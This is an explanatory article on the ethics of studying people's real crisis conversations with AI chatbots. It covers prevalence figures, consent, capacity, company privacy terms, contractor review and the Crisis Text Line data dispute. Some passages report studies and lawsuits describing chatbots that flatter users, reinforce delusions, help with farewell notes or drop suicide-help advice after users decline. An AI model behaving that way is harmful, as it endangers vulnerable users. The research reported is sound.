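# The research ethics of studying vulnerable users' real AI conversations for safety

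## Crisis conversations with chatbots and why people study them

A crisis conversation is an exchange with an AI chatbot in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, mania or intent to harm someone. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or voices, and mania is a period of racing energy, grand ideas and little sleep. Companies that run chatbots hold large numbers of these conversations, and their staff and academic researchers study them to make the systems safer. These researchers, or the software they use, read some of the most private things people write down, often without asking the writers about that particular use. Research ethics, the principles and rules for studies of people, developed around patients and volunteers whom a researcher could meet and ask. People still disagree about how well it fits stored chat logs.

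Most of these chatbots are general-purpose products, and people seldom open them to discuss a crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) defines a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. Such a moment can come while the person is doing something else. In an interview for *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei uses the term "relational drift" for the way people start using a chatbot for work or errands and gradually begin talking about their personal lives.

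In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old woman tells a chatbot late at night that she plans to end her life, and mentions her town, her job and her brother. She wants an answer, and is probably not thinking about whether a person will ever read her messages.

### How common these conversations are

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent appear in about 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000.

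OpenAI did not convert these shares into numbers of people. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the resulting headcounts as 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may be in both groups, so the two numbers can't be added to get a total.

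OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods developed, and that any detector sensitive enough to be useful would raise false alarms. When software searches for something rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the software is usually right. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are in real danger, and that a detector catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 999 people who are in no danger, so more than half of its alarms would be false, even though it classified about 99.9% of users correctly. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger.

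OpenAI has since written about the subject at least twice, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), without giving a new rate. ChatGPT's user base had grown to more than 1.2 billion a week by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg. If the 2025 rates still held, about 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. This projection is shaky because both the model and its users have changed.

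The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports that, according to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, about one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's sense of reality. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's rates, which describe the state the user appears to be in, because it concerns a conversation's possible effect on the user.

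Estimates of how often people discuss mental health with chatbots can depend heavily on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to analyze 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that 0.21% involved real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way. Neither figure is a count of crises.

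*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of that group, 63.3% had told no one they did so, which means that in most cases no parent, friend or doctor is in a position to notice a bad answer.

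### Why safety researchers want the real thing

OpenAI estimates that about one in 2,000 ChatGPT messages shows signs of suicidal thinking, so a random sample would contain few examples, and the chatbot may well have handled those properly. Published tests do little to make up for this shortage. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal thinking together accounted for under 0.7% of the queries in the health AI tests it examined. Of the 73 queries about suicidal thinking, only nine came from tests built as conversations.

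Safeguards also tend to fail late in a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company later added that warning signs can be spread across separate conversations that each look harmless on their own.

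Testing only a chatbot's first reply can miss what it does after a user declines its advice to seek help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The scripted user then declined each recommendation, up to ten times. One model almost always stopped recommending help at the first refusal (it continued after 0.01 refusals on average), while another continued after an average of 9.94. In all five product lines where the team could compare two versions, the newer version stopped sooner, so a good result for one release is weak evidence about the next.

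But Nepal and colleagues found all this without using any real user's data. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, also avoided such data by simulating more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce found leading models far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide outright or to reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Testers can write long scripts about rare events, so rarity and length do not by themselves justify studying real conversations.

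Testers cannot easily simulate a believable person. Nepal and colleagues point out that their test user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time, whereas real people soften, explain or reverse a refusal. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that no clinically grounded test of general-purpose chatbots has yet been shown to predict real-world safety or outcomes for high-risk users. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues tested chatbots with invented therapy scenarios, and Moore then decided that simulations were not enough to understand how the trouble develops between a person and a chatbot. The later work that Mills Rodrigo describes used the chat logs of 19 people, which held nearly 400,000 messages, an average of more than 20,000 each, and would have been hard to invent.

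### The principles, and what "vulnerable" means

Researchers would learn the most from the conversations of people who are poorly placed to object to being studied. Discussions of this problem usually start with the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Congress created the commission after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment. The commission set out three principles.

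Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves and to protect those whose capacity to decide is reduced. This principle is the source of the requirement for informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by a person who is able to decide and understands what they are agreeing to. Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to maximize a study's possible benefits while minimizing its possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it.

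The principles support different conclusions about the woman writing at night. Respect for persons requires asking for her consent, and protecting her if she is in no state to give it. Beneficence requires weighing the help her conversation might give the next user against the harm to her if a reader recognises her brother. On justice, the commission warned against repeatedly drawing on certain groups because they are easy to reach, and few sources of human data are easier to reach than a log already on a company's servers.

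Researchers faced these questions before they studied chatbot conversations. In *Accessing Online Data for Youth Mental Health Research*, Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues (2017) planned a study of messages from Kooth, a British online counselling service for young people. They wanted the posts that moderators or filters had removed from its open forum, because a filter that deletes a post for swearing may also delete a sign of danger that a moderator should see. They did not seek the private sessions with counsellors, where users expect more privacy. A late-night exchange with a chatbot is more like those sessions than the forum. The researchers also observed that distress may make people less aware of being watched.

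The Belmont Report treats vulnerability mostly as a feature of groups. It lists racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions, and warns that dependence or illness makes them easy to recruit and less free to refuse. The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that such lists work as labels, which mark everyone in a group as permanently vulnerable in the same way and miss vulnerable people outside the listed groups. Luna proposed thinking instead of layers of vulnerability that arise from a person's circumstances. One person may have several layers, and a change of circumstances can remove one while leaving the rest. In later work, Luna added that researchers should deal first with the layers that trigger others.

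The 24-year-old woman is an adult and may belong to no protected group, so a list of vulnerable groups could miss her. Under the layered approach, she is vulnerable because she is suicidal, may be alone, depends for the moment on the chatbot, and does not know who can read the record. Some of these layers may pass by morning. The record will remain, but a researcher could reduce the risk it poses by removing the name of her town or by waiting to ask for her consent. In this sense, a vulnerable user is one whose age, state of mind or circumstances make them less able to protect their own interests.

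Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Most were already in clinical care. The most common reason participants gave for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden other people. Those who had thought of suicide in the past year reported more harmful chatbot behaviour and more reliance on the chatbot than the others. The more severe a participant's condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate in a crisis.

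Luna's approach is harder to put into practice than sorting people by label. Labels are crude, but a company can assign them quickly from an account record. To find out which layers of vulnerability a particular user has, a person or a program must first examine the conversation, which is the step whose ethics are in question.

### Four activities that people confuse

Which rules apply to the person reading a conversation depends heavily on why they are reading it.

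Some monitoring of users' conversations is part of running a chatbot service. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a small AI model that scans conversations with Claude and can bring up a banner with helplines when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that a small team of trained people reviews a worrying case before ChatGPT alerts the friend or relative the user chose in advance.

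Enforcing the rules is a separate task, even when the same kind of software triggers it. If the woman had told Claude that she was 17, Anthropic would have flagged the conversation for review and closed the account once it confirmed her age, because it admits only adults. If she had told ChatGPT that she planned to hurt someone else, reviewers who could ban her might have read the exchange, under the process OpenAI described in August 2025.

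Companies use past conversations to improve how their chatbots behave in future ones. OpenAI says it uses data from real conversations, among other tools, to identify where risks arise before it retrains the model. Anthropic takes troubled conversations that users submitted through its feedback button and has newer models continue them from the middle, to see whether those models can recover from an older model's mistakes.

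The Belmont Report describes research as aiming at knowledge that applies beyond the case being studied. McBain, Zhang and colleagues did research in this sense when they measured how much the count of mental health conversations depends on the definition used. Their result is meant for anyone who needs to count such conversations, rather than for fixing a particular chatbot.

In practice, the four activities overlap. OpenAI's prevalence estimates came out of an effort to improve ChatGPT, yet McBain, Zhang and colleagues cite one of them in a medical journal as a finding about the world. The same transcript may be used in all four activities, perhaps by the same employee. The woman in the example wrote to the chatbot to get a reply. Training the next model on her words, or counting them in a journal article, is secondary use, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which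 the person gave it.

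## How companies read crisis conversations and what their terms allow

When the woman in the example sends her late-night message, it becomes a company record. What the company's staff may do with it depends largely on the terms she accepted when she opened her account, perhaps long before the crisis (whether accepting them counts as consent is a separate question). For an ordinary ChatGPT account in the United States, the main document is OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), last updated on September 10, 2026. It does not mention suicide or mental health, and OpenAI relies on the same general permissions for a crisis conversation as for an ordinary one.

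### Storage and automatic flagging

A clause on "User Content" lets OpenAI store a user's prompts and any files, images, audio and video she uploads. Other clauses let it collect her name, date of birth, payment details, IP address and rough location. Many of the people who later handle her messages may never see those details, but the company can connect them to the conversation, as it must to close her account or alert a friend she has named.

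If she had used a ChatGPT account run by her employer, the employer's administrators could have had access to her conversations. If she had used another company's app built on OpenAI's models, this policy would not have applied, because it excludes content that OpenAI processes on behalf of business customers. She would have had to check the app's own terms, and might not have known whose model she was talking to.

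Automatic flagging relies on two permissions. OpenAI may monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. It may also use personal data to prevent harm to the user or to others. The second permission fits a suicidal user better, because she has not misused anything. Software does most of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review.

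OpenAI held users' conversations for a long time before it searched them for signs of a crisis. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress, and OpenAI did not see how often disturbing conversations were happening. A critic of routine access could point out that the stored data did little for users in trouble, though a supporter could answer that the company should have started looking sooner.

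Flagging can also create a new record about the user. OpenAI now uses "safety summaries", which record signs of risk from earlier conversations so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later ones. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries may therefore contain mistakes, and a false note that someone was suicidal last week could affect how ChatGPT answers them this week.

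OpenAI states in the policy that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you", yet software that looks for suicidal intent seems to infer something very sensitive. The statement appears among disclosures for US state privacy laws, where such phrases can have narrow legal meanings, so it may be consistent with this kind of detection, but an ordinary user would have trouble working out how.

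### The people who read flagged conversations

OpenAI does not plainly tell users anywhere in the policy that people may read their conversations. A careful user could infer it from the monitoring clause and the vendor clause. The vendor clause allows many outside firms, including those that provide "support and safety services", to access personal data, but only on OpenAI's instructions and only to do their work for the company.

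The reason a conversation is flagged affects who reads it and what they can do about it. OpenAI may ban users who plan violence. For users at risk of self-harm, OpenAI states in *Our commitment to community safety* that it aims to avoid helping with harmful acts, calm the situation and guide the person towards help. ChatGPT can do much of this without a human reading the conversation, except where the Trusted Contact feature requires human review.

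The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that trawls through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, one of its subjects, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Her comparison captures the privacy problem well, since few people expect a stranger to read their diary as part of a job. The headline points to a separate problem, that the reading may come too late to help the person who wrote the messages.

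A small team of reviewers would fall behind. If one reviewer could assess 100 users a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need about 2,400 reviewers to look once at each of the 1.2 million people a week in the 2025 suicide estimate, before counting false alarms or threats to other people. With a much smaller staff, it has to use software to select which conversations a person sees, and no reviewer sees the users whom the software misses.

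### Project Lily

OpenAI also pays people outside its safety teams to judge ChatGPT's answers, and they may come across a crisis conversation that no detector flagged. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI uses their judgments to improve later ones. Cox based the report on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

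Some of this work directly concerns safety. The documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human-like and to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Several lawsuits allege that an excessively sycophantic model contributed to users' suicides. A contractor who rates a flattering reply to a delusional user may therefore be helping other people with delusions, even if the project's main purpose is to improve the product.

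The policy permits this under a clause that lets OpenAI use content to improve its services, "for example to train the models that power ChatGPT". The vendor clause covers sharing that content with contractors. Neither clause mentions a person reading and scoring a conversation. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their chats.

OpenAI's contractors do not see usernames, and the company says it tries to remove personal information before a prompt reaches them, though it concedes that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories", the information ChatGPT has retained about the person, above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before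 and where they may live. In the woman's case, a filter might remove her brother's name from the message while the summary showed the reviewer which country she lived in and that she had asked about sleeping pills for months. These details may help a contractor judge whether a reply suited her, but they also make her easier to recognize.

At OpenAI's 2025 rate of one message in 2,000, a million messages picked at random would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The number contractors would actually see depends on how OpenAI picks conversations for rating and what it filters out first. But a project of this size would probably expose contractors to crisis conversations regularly, even if nobody looked for such conversations.

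404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Google tells users in its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats. Such a notice is easy to add, and a user who sees it can decide to leave out a name. Constantin also argues that EU law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected the conversations, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote them.

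Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users later filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of a large group of people with the same complaint. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. The suit represents only the two plaintiffs unless a judge certifies the class. Based on its answers to 404 Media, OpenAI could respond that it hides usernames, filters out personal information and discloses human review on a help page. The plaintiffs could reply that users who look for such a disclosure would look in the privacy policy, which mentions only vendors and improvement.

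Later in September 2026, a second 404 Media investigation raised doubts about how well OpenAI's contractors follow instructions. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026), the investigation found that some people reviewing AI outputs had lost their jobs or been taken off projects for using AI tools, despite an explicit ban. Reviews written with a chatbot are less useful to a company that is paying for human judgment. They also put privacy at risk, because a contractor who pasted a user's conversation into another company's tool would create a copy that OpenAI could neither control nor delete. The finding does not establish that anyone did this with a real conversation, but the ban is a weak safeguard because some contractors ignored it.

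### What opting out stops

ChatGPT users can keep their conversations out of training by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which appears to be on by default. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a test in which its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin. They left every account setting at its default except this one, which they turned off. Users who don't change the setting, probably including most people in a crisis, therefore leave their conversations available for training.

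IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) explains that switching the setting off stops new chats from entering training but does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible. Suppose the woman writes to ChatGPT on Monday night, reads about Project Lily on Tuesday and opts out at once. Her next conversation would stay out of training, but Monday's, the one she is worried about, could still go to a contractor.

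The setting also does not stop monitoring, because it opts her out only of model training. Classifiers would still scan her messages, and safety reviewers could still read them. Its effect on research is less clear. In one table, OpenAI lists improving its services and conducting research as a purpose, "including using your Content to train our models (subject to your control)". The bracketed words directly follow the mention of training, so they probably do not give her control over other research.

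### Internal research and publication

OpenAI's policy lists research as a purpose in the same clause as improving and developing its services. The example given is developing new features, which few readers would connect with a study of suicidal users. OpenAI may also de-identify or aggregate personal data, use the result for research, and share it with third parties for purposes such as improving its services. It promises to keep de-identified information in that form and not to try to re-identify it unless the law requires it. OpenAI does not promise in the policy that an ethics board will review a study or that it will publish what it learns.

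OpenAI has asked people to take part in some of its research. With researchers at MIT, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 recruits. The results, published in March 2025, were troubling for the heaviest users. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of how badly some users had fared.

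This episode complicates the usual case for studying conversations. If a finding sits unused for months, the people who supplied the data have given something up for a benefit that nobody has yet delivered. The employees' objection about sample size can also be used to argue for studying stored logs, which cover far more people than any group of recruits. But the delay came partly from how the company made decisions, which a larger sample would not necessarily have changed.

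When OpenAI publishes findings, it mostly releases summaries. Besides its prevalence estimates, it reported in October 2025 that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Publishing summaries protects users much better than publishing transcripts would, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the company classified a particular conversation correctly or judging the improved replies for themselves.

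### Deletion and its exceptions

Users can delete their conversations. OpenAI says it will remove deleted personal data from its systems within 30 days, and it treats Temporary Chats, which do not stay in the user's history, similarly. The policy has several exceptions, some of which are important for crisis conversations.

If the user has allowed training, the company may already have de-identified the conversation and separated it from the account, in which case the 30-day promise no longer applies. The woman could delete her conversation in the morning and be unable to tell whether a copy without her name had already gone into a training set. OpenAI may also keep data longer for security, safety or legal reasons. If it bans content or an account for breaking its rules, it may retain that data to protect its services, and the policy sets no time limit.

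Telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts does not in itself clearly break OpenAI's rules, which the company says prohibit the *promotion* of suicide and self-harm. Someone in distress may still say things that software or a reviewer treats as a violation, such as a threat against a former partner. OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this material, because a banned user may return under another name, and investigators may need to know what happened before a death. But an open-ended retention period means the user cannot find out when, or whether, the record will be deleted.

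### The New York Times order

In 2025, a court order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as possible evidence. On May 13, US Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep and set apart all output logs it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because privacy laws required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

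Courts commonly require the parties to a lawsuit to keep evidence, and Wang described the logs as data that OpenAI "has been destroying". To the plaintiffs, OpenAI was erasing records that might show it had copied their articles. The users were not parties to the case, and many had asked OpenAI to delete their conversations.

OpenAI published *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* on June 5, 2025, twenty-three days after the order. The company called the demand an overreach based on speculation and said it was appealing. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, along with most business customers using OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. Large organizations therefore kept the deletion terms they had negotiated, but the usual deletion terms no longer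 applied to people who had confided in a free account and then deleted the conversation.

OpenAI said it held the preserved data in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. If OpenAI did this, no contractor or researcher could use the deleted chats, so the order exposed users less than its wording might suggest. But the chats still existed, and a breach or a later court order could expose them.

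The arrangement also put OpenAI in an awkward position, because fighting the plaintiffs' search meant storing everyone's conversations for longer. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, a 2025 news report, the company was negotiating a process that would let the plaintiffs search the retained data. An earlier search might let OpenAI delete the rest of the data sooner. If it kept fighting, a breach in the meantime would expose more conversations.

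OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but in an October update the company said it would go on storing limited user data from April to September 2025 because the New York Times was still demanding it. The period probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the middle of that month were still within their 30-day retention period when Wang issued the order. The company was no longer required to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also said it would not give the stored data to the newspaper, the court or anyone else "at this time".

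The dispute then moved from keeping conversations to handing them over. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations written between December 2022 and November 2024. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A random sample of that size probably contains thousands of crisis conversations, whose writers had no reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers might search them.

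### Anthropic and companion apps

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it too uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, this applies only to users who have turned on the setting that allows it, and the company removes account identifiers first. But when Anthropic introduced the choice in August 2025, the notice it showed existing users had the setting already turned on, so a person who clicked through quickly would have agreed.

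The privacy policy that Anthropic adopted the following month still lets the company use conversations from users who have opted out to improve its models if the user submits the conversation as feedback or the company's systems flag it for safety review. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its rules and advance AI safety research. Crisis conversations are more likely than most to be flagged, so this exception may affect many of the users with the strongest reasons to opt out. Anthropic's wording is at least more specific than OpenAI's, because it names safety research while OpenAI's refers to research in general.

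The table compares the two companies' consumer terms, using OpenAI's policy of September 2026 and the terms Anthropic introduced in August and September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default for training | On | User chooses, but the 2025 notice had the switch set to on |
| What opting out stops | Training on new chats | Training on new chats, and future training runs on stored ones |
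| What it does not stop | Safety monitoring; use of earlier eligible chats | Use of chats flagged for safety review or submitted as feedback |
| How long flagged chats are kept | No fixed period for banned content | Up to two years, and up to seven for the scores that classifiers assign |
| Who outside may see chats | Vendors, authorities, administrators of work accounts and others | Service providers, authorities and others |
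| Research as a named purpose | Yes | Yes, including AI safety research |

Anthropic's time limits are easier to hold it to than OpenAI's open-ended clause, although two years is a long time for a company to keep a record of someone's crisis. Anthropic usually keeps ordinary conversations for 30 days, but it may keep them for up to five years if the user allows training. A user who agrees to training to help make Claude safer therefore also accepts much longer storage.

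Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, invite people to confide from the first message. Their terms can be considerably worse than those of the large laboratories. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million. The authority found that, as of early February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had a privacy policy that was inadequate in several respects, and had no system for checking users' ages. A teenager could therefore have told Replika about wanting to die even though Luka had identified no legal basis for keeping the message.

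## Whether people in crisis can consent to being studied

A user can give a company permission under its terms without giving informed consent. Informed consent to research requires a person to be told what the researchers will do, understand it, have capacity (the mental ability to make this particular decision), and choose voluntarily. Which of these is missing depends partly on when the person agrees.

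### Agreeing months earlier or that night

Suppose the 24-year-old woman opened her ChatGPT account in March to get help with a job application, and in October wrote about ending her life. In March she probably had the capacity to consent, and she was under little pressure, because she could have used another chatbot or none. But she was poorly informed. OpenAI's policy is vague about research, and nobody could have told her what she would be confiding by October, so if she thought about a stranger reading her chats, she probably expected them to read only about things like her job application.

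If she had opened the account on the night itself, she would have known what she was about to disclose. But she would hardly have read the terms closely, and refusing them would have meant losing the conversation she had come for. The pressure to accept is worse for people with nowhere else to go. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer texts from people in crisis, runs an optional survey after its conversations. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), reports that about two-thirds of texters appear to have no access to professional mental health support.

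Whenever users click to agree to a study, it is doubtful that they understand it, because a click doesn't test understanding. In a clinic, a researcher can check this by asking a volunteer to explain the study back, then go over whatever they got wrong.

Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data*, argue for a stricter standard in which consent is also specific, revertible and unburdensome. Terms of service are rarely specific, and consent given through them is only partly revertible if a company has already made a de-identified copy of the data. The requirement that consent be unburdensome conflicts with the others, because a form long enough to inform a suicidal person properly would be a burden to read.

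### Whether suicidal people have the capacity to decide

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people who are thinking of suicide cannot consent to anything.

Researchers usually measure capacity with a structured interview that tests four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. A review by Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, describes an early study that tested the first three abilities in 92 people in hospital with major depression. Of these patients, 22 (23.9%) were impaired in at least one. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* gives impairment rates of 5.4% for understanding and 7.6% for reasoning from research by the same team. Difficulty with appreciation was more common, which matters here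 because a user may understand a sentence about research without seeing that it covers what she is about to type. Users who are not depressed probably make the same mistake.

More recent results are less reassuring. Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, tested 60 depressed inpatients in France. About 60% fell below the threshold for understanding, 53% for reasoning and 30% for appreciation. The 33 patients who had attempted suicide scored lower on all four abilities tested than the 27 who had not. They were also more depressed. After the team adjusted for this, the difference in understanding was no longer statistically significant, but the other three differences remained.

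The sample was small, and one psychiatrist assessed both the patients' suicide history and their capacity, so knowing a patient's history could have influenced the capacity assessment. A past attempt is also different from being suicidal now. The interviews concerned treatment rather than research, and Olié and colleagues cite two earlier studies of consent to research that found no impairment in depressed patients. All 60 patients in their study gave written consent to take part, including the 36 who scored as impaired in understanding, so the hospital evidently did not treat a low score as enough to rule out consent.

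Capacity also comes and goes, including in psychosis and mania. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review of 30 publications, describes patients who could still make treatment decisions despite partial impairment, and others who lost the ability and regained it. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* finds that most people with an addiction can consent to research, and notes a general view that riskier studies require greater capacity. The woman might therefore be able to consent to software counting her conversation, but not to a contractor reading all of it.

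Assuming that people in crisis cannot consent can also do harm. In *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019) at the US National Institute of Mental Health point out that many investigators and ethicists want to restrict the research suicidal people can join. Partly for that reason, there are few studies of acute suicidal crises, and clinicians have few tools for treating them. The team concludes that research with suicidal people can be safe and ethical.

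None of these findings applies neatly to a person writing to a chatbot alone during a crisis. The tests require an interviewer, which a chatbot company does not have, so it cannot tell which users had the capacity to consent when they wrote. Treating all of them as capable, or all of them as incapable, would misjudge many people.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

The fullest public argument about consent and crisis conversations concerns Crisis Text Line, which had to decide what to do with its records years before chatbots were common. The service opened in 2013 and stored its texts so that one counselor could take over from another. It later used them to train counselors without texters' explicit consent. danah boyd, a technology scholar and founding board member, supported this, and recalls in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) concluding that it would be unethical *not*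 to do so. The service also analyzed past texts to decide whom to help first when counselors were short.

After academics asked for access to its data, Crisis Text Line invited applications to a pilot programme in February 2016. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes the pilot. More than 100 research teams applied, and 20 were accepted after review by staff and a 15-member data ethics committee. Each team also needed approval from its own university's ethics board. Staff removed names and addresses and made other identifying details less specific, such as the name of a texter's university. The teams worked on remote machines that blocked copying and exporting, and they could not plan to make money from their results. The pilot cost about $900,000, more than the organisation had expected. No team had yet published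 when the paper went to press.

Texters learned of all this through a link to the terms of service (ToS) sent before every conversation. "A ToS is not consent," boyd wrote, adding that people who came in crisis were not agreeing to be studied and that no one would read the terms. boyd backed the research anyway, because it could help counselors and later texters, and relied on contracts and vetting to protect people.

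While the pilot was recruiting, Crisis Text Line's website promised researchers and the public that there would be "no commercial use. Never ever ever." The promise had gone from the site by July 29, 2017, according to Reierson's (2024) *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. The academic programme closed at the end of September. Loris.ai, a for-profit company that built customer service software, was founded on November 16 with the same chief executive as Crisis Text Line. In January 2018 it obtained a licence to use de-identified conversations.

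boyd gives a more sympathetic account of the motives. The nonprofit needed money, and the board had refused offers to buy its data outright. Volunteers kept reporting that their training helped them at work, so a company that taught those skills to businesses seemed to fit the mission, and Crisis Text Line would keep a large stake in it. boyd struggled with the decision, voted for it in the hope that fewer people would come to need a crisis line, and now regrets the vote.

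Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022, to a furious reaction. The next day, as Reierson documents, Crisis Text Line defended itself by citing the 2019 paper, although that paper concerned academic research. The privacy group EPIC (2022) had supported giving academics scrubbed data, but judged that commercial use of the messages "crosses an ethical line" however carefully anyone processes them. On January 31, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it held. It also promised to make it clearer what people were agreeing to.

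WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asked whether you would keep texting if a reply told you that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. Pendse and colleagues recount that Sigmund Freud used patients' cases without asking them because he believed they might never have spoken if they had expected a scientific use. He was probably right about some of them. But if people would have stopped talking had they known about the use, the fact that they talked cannot count as agreement to it.

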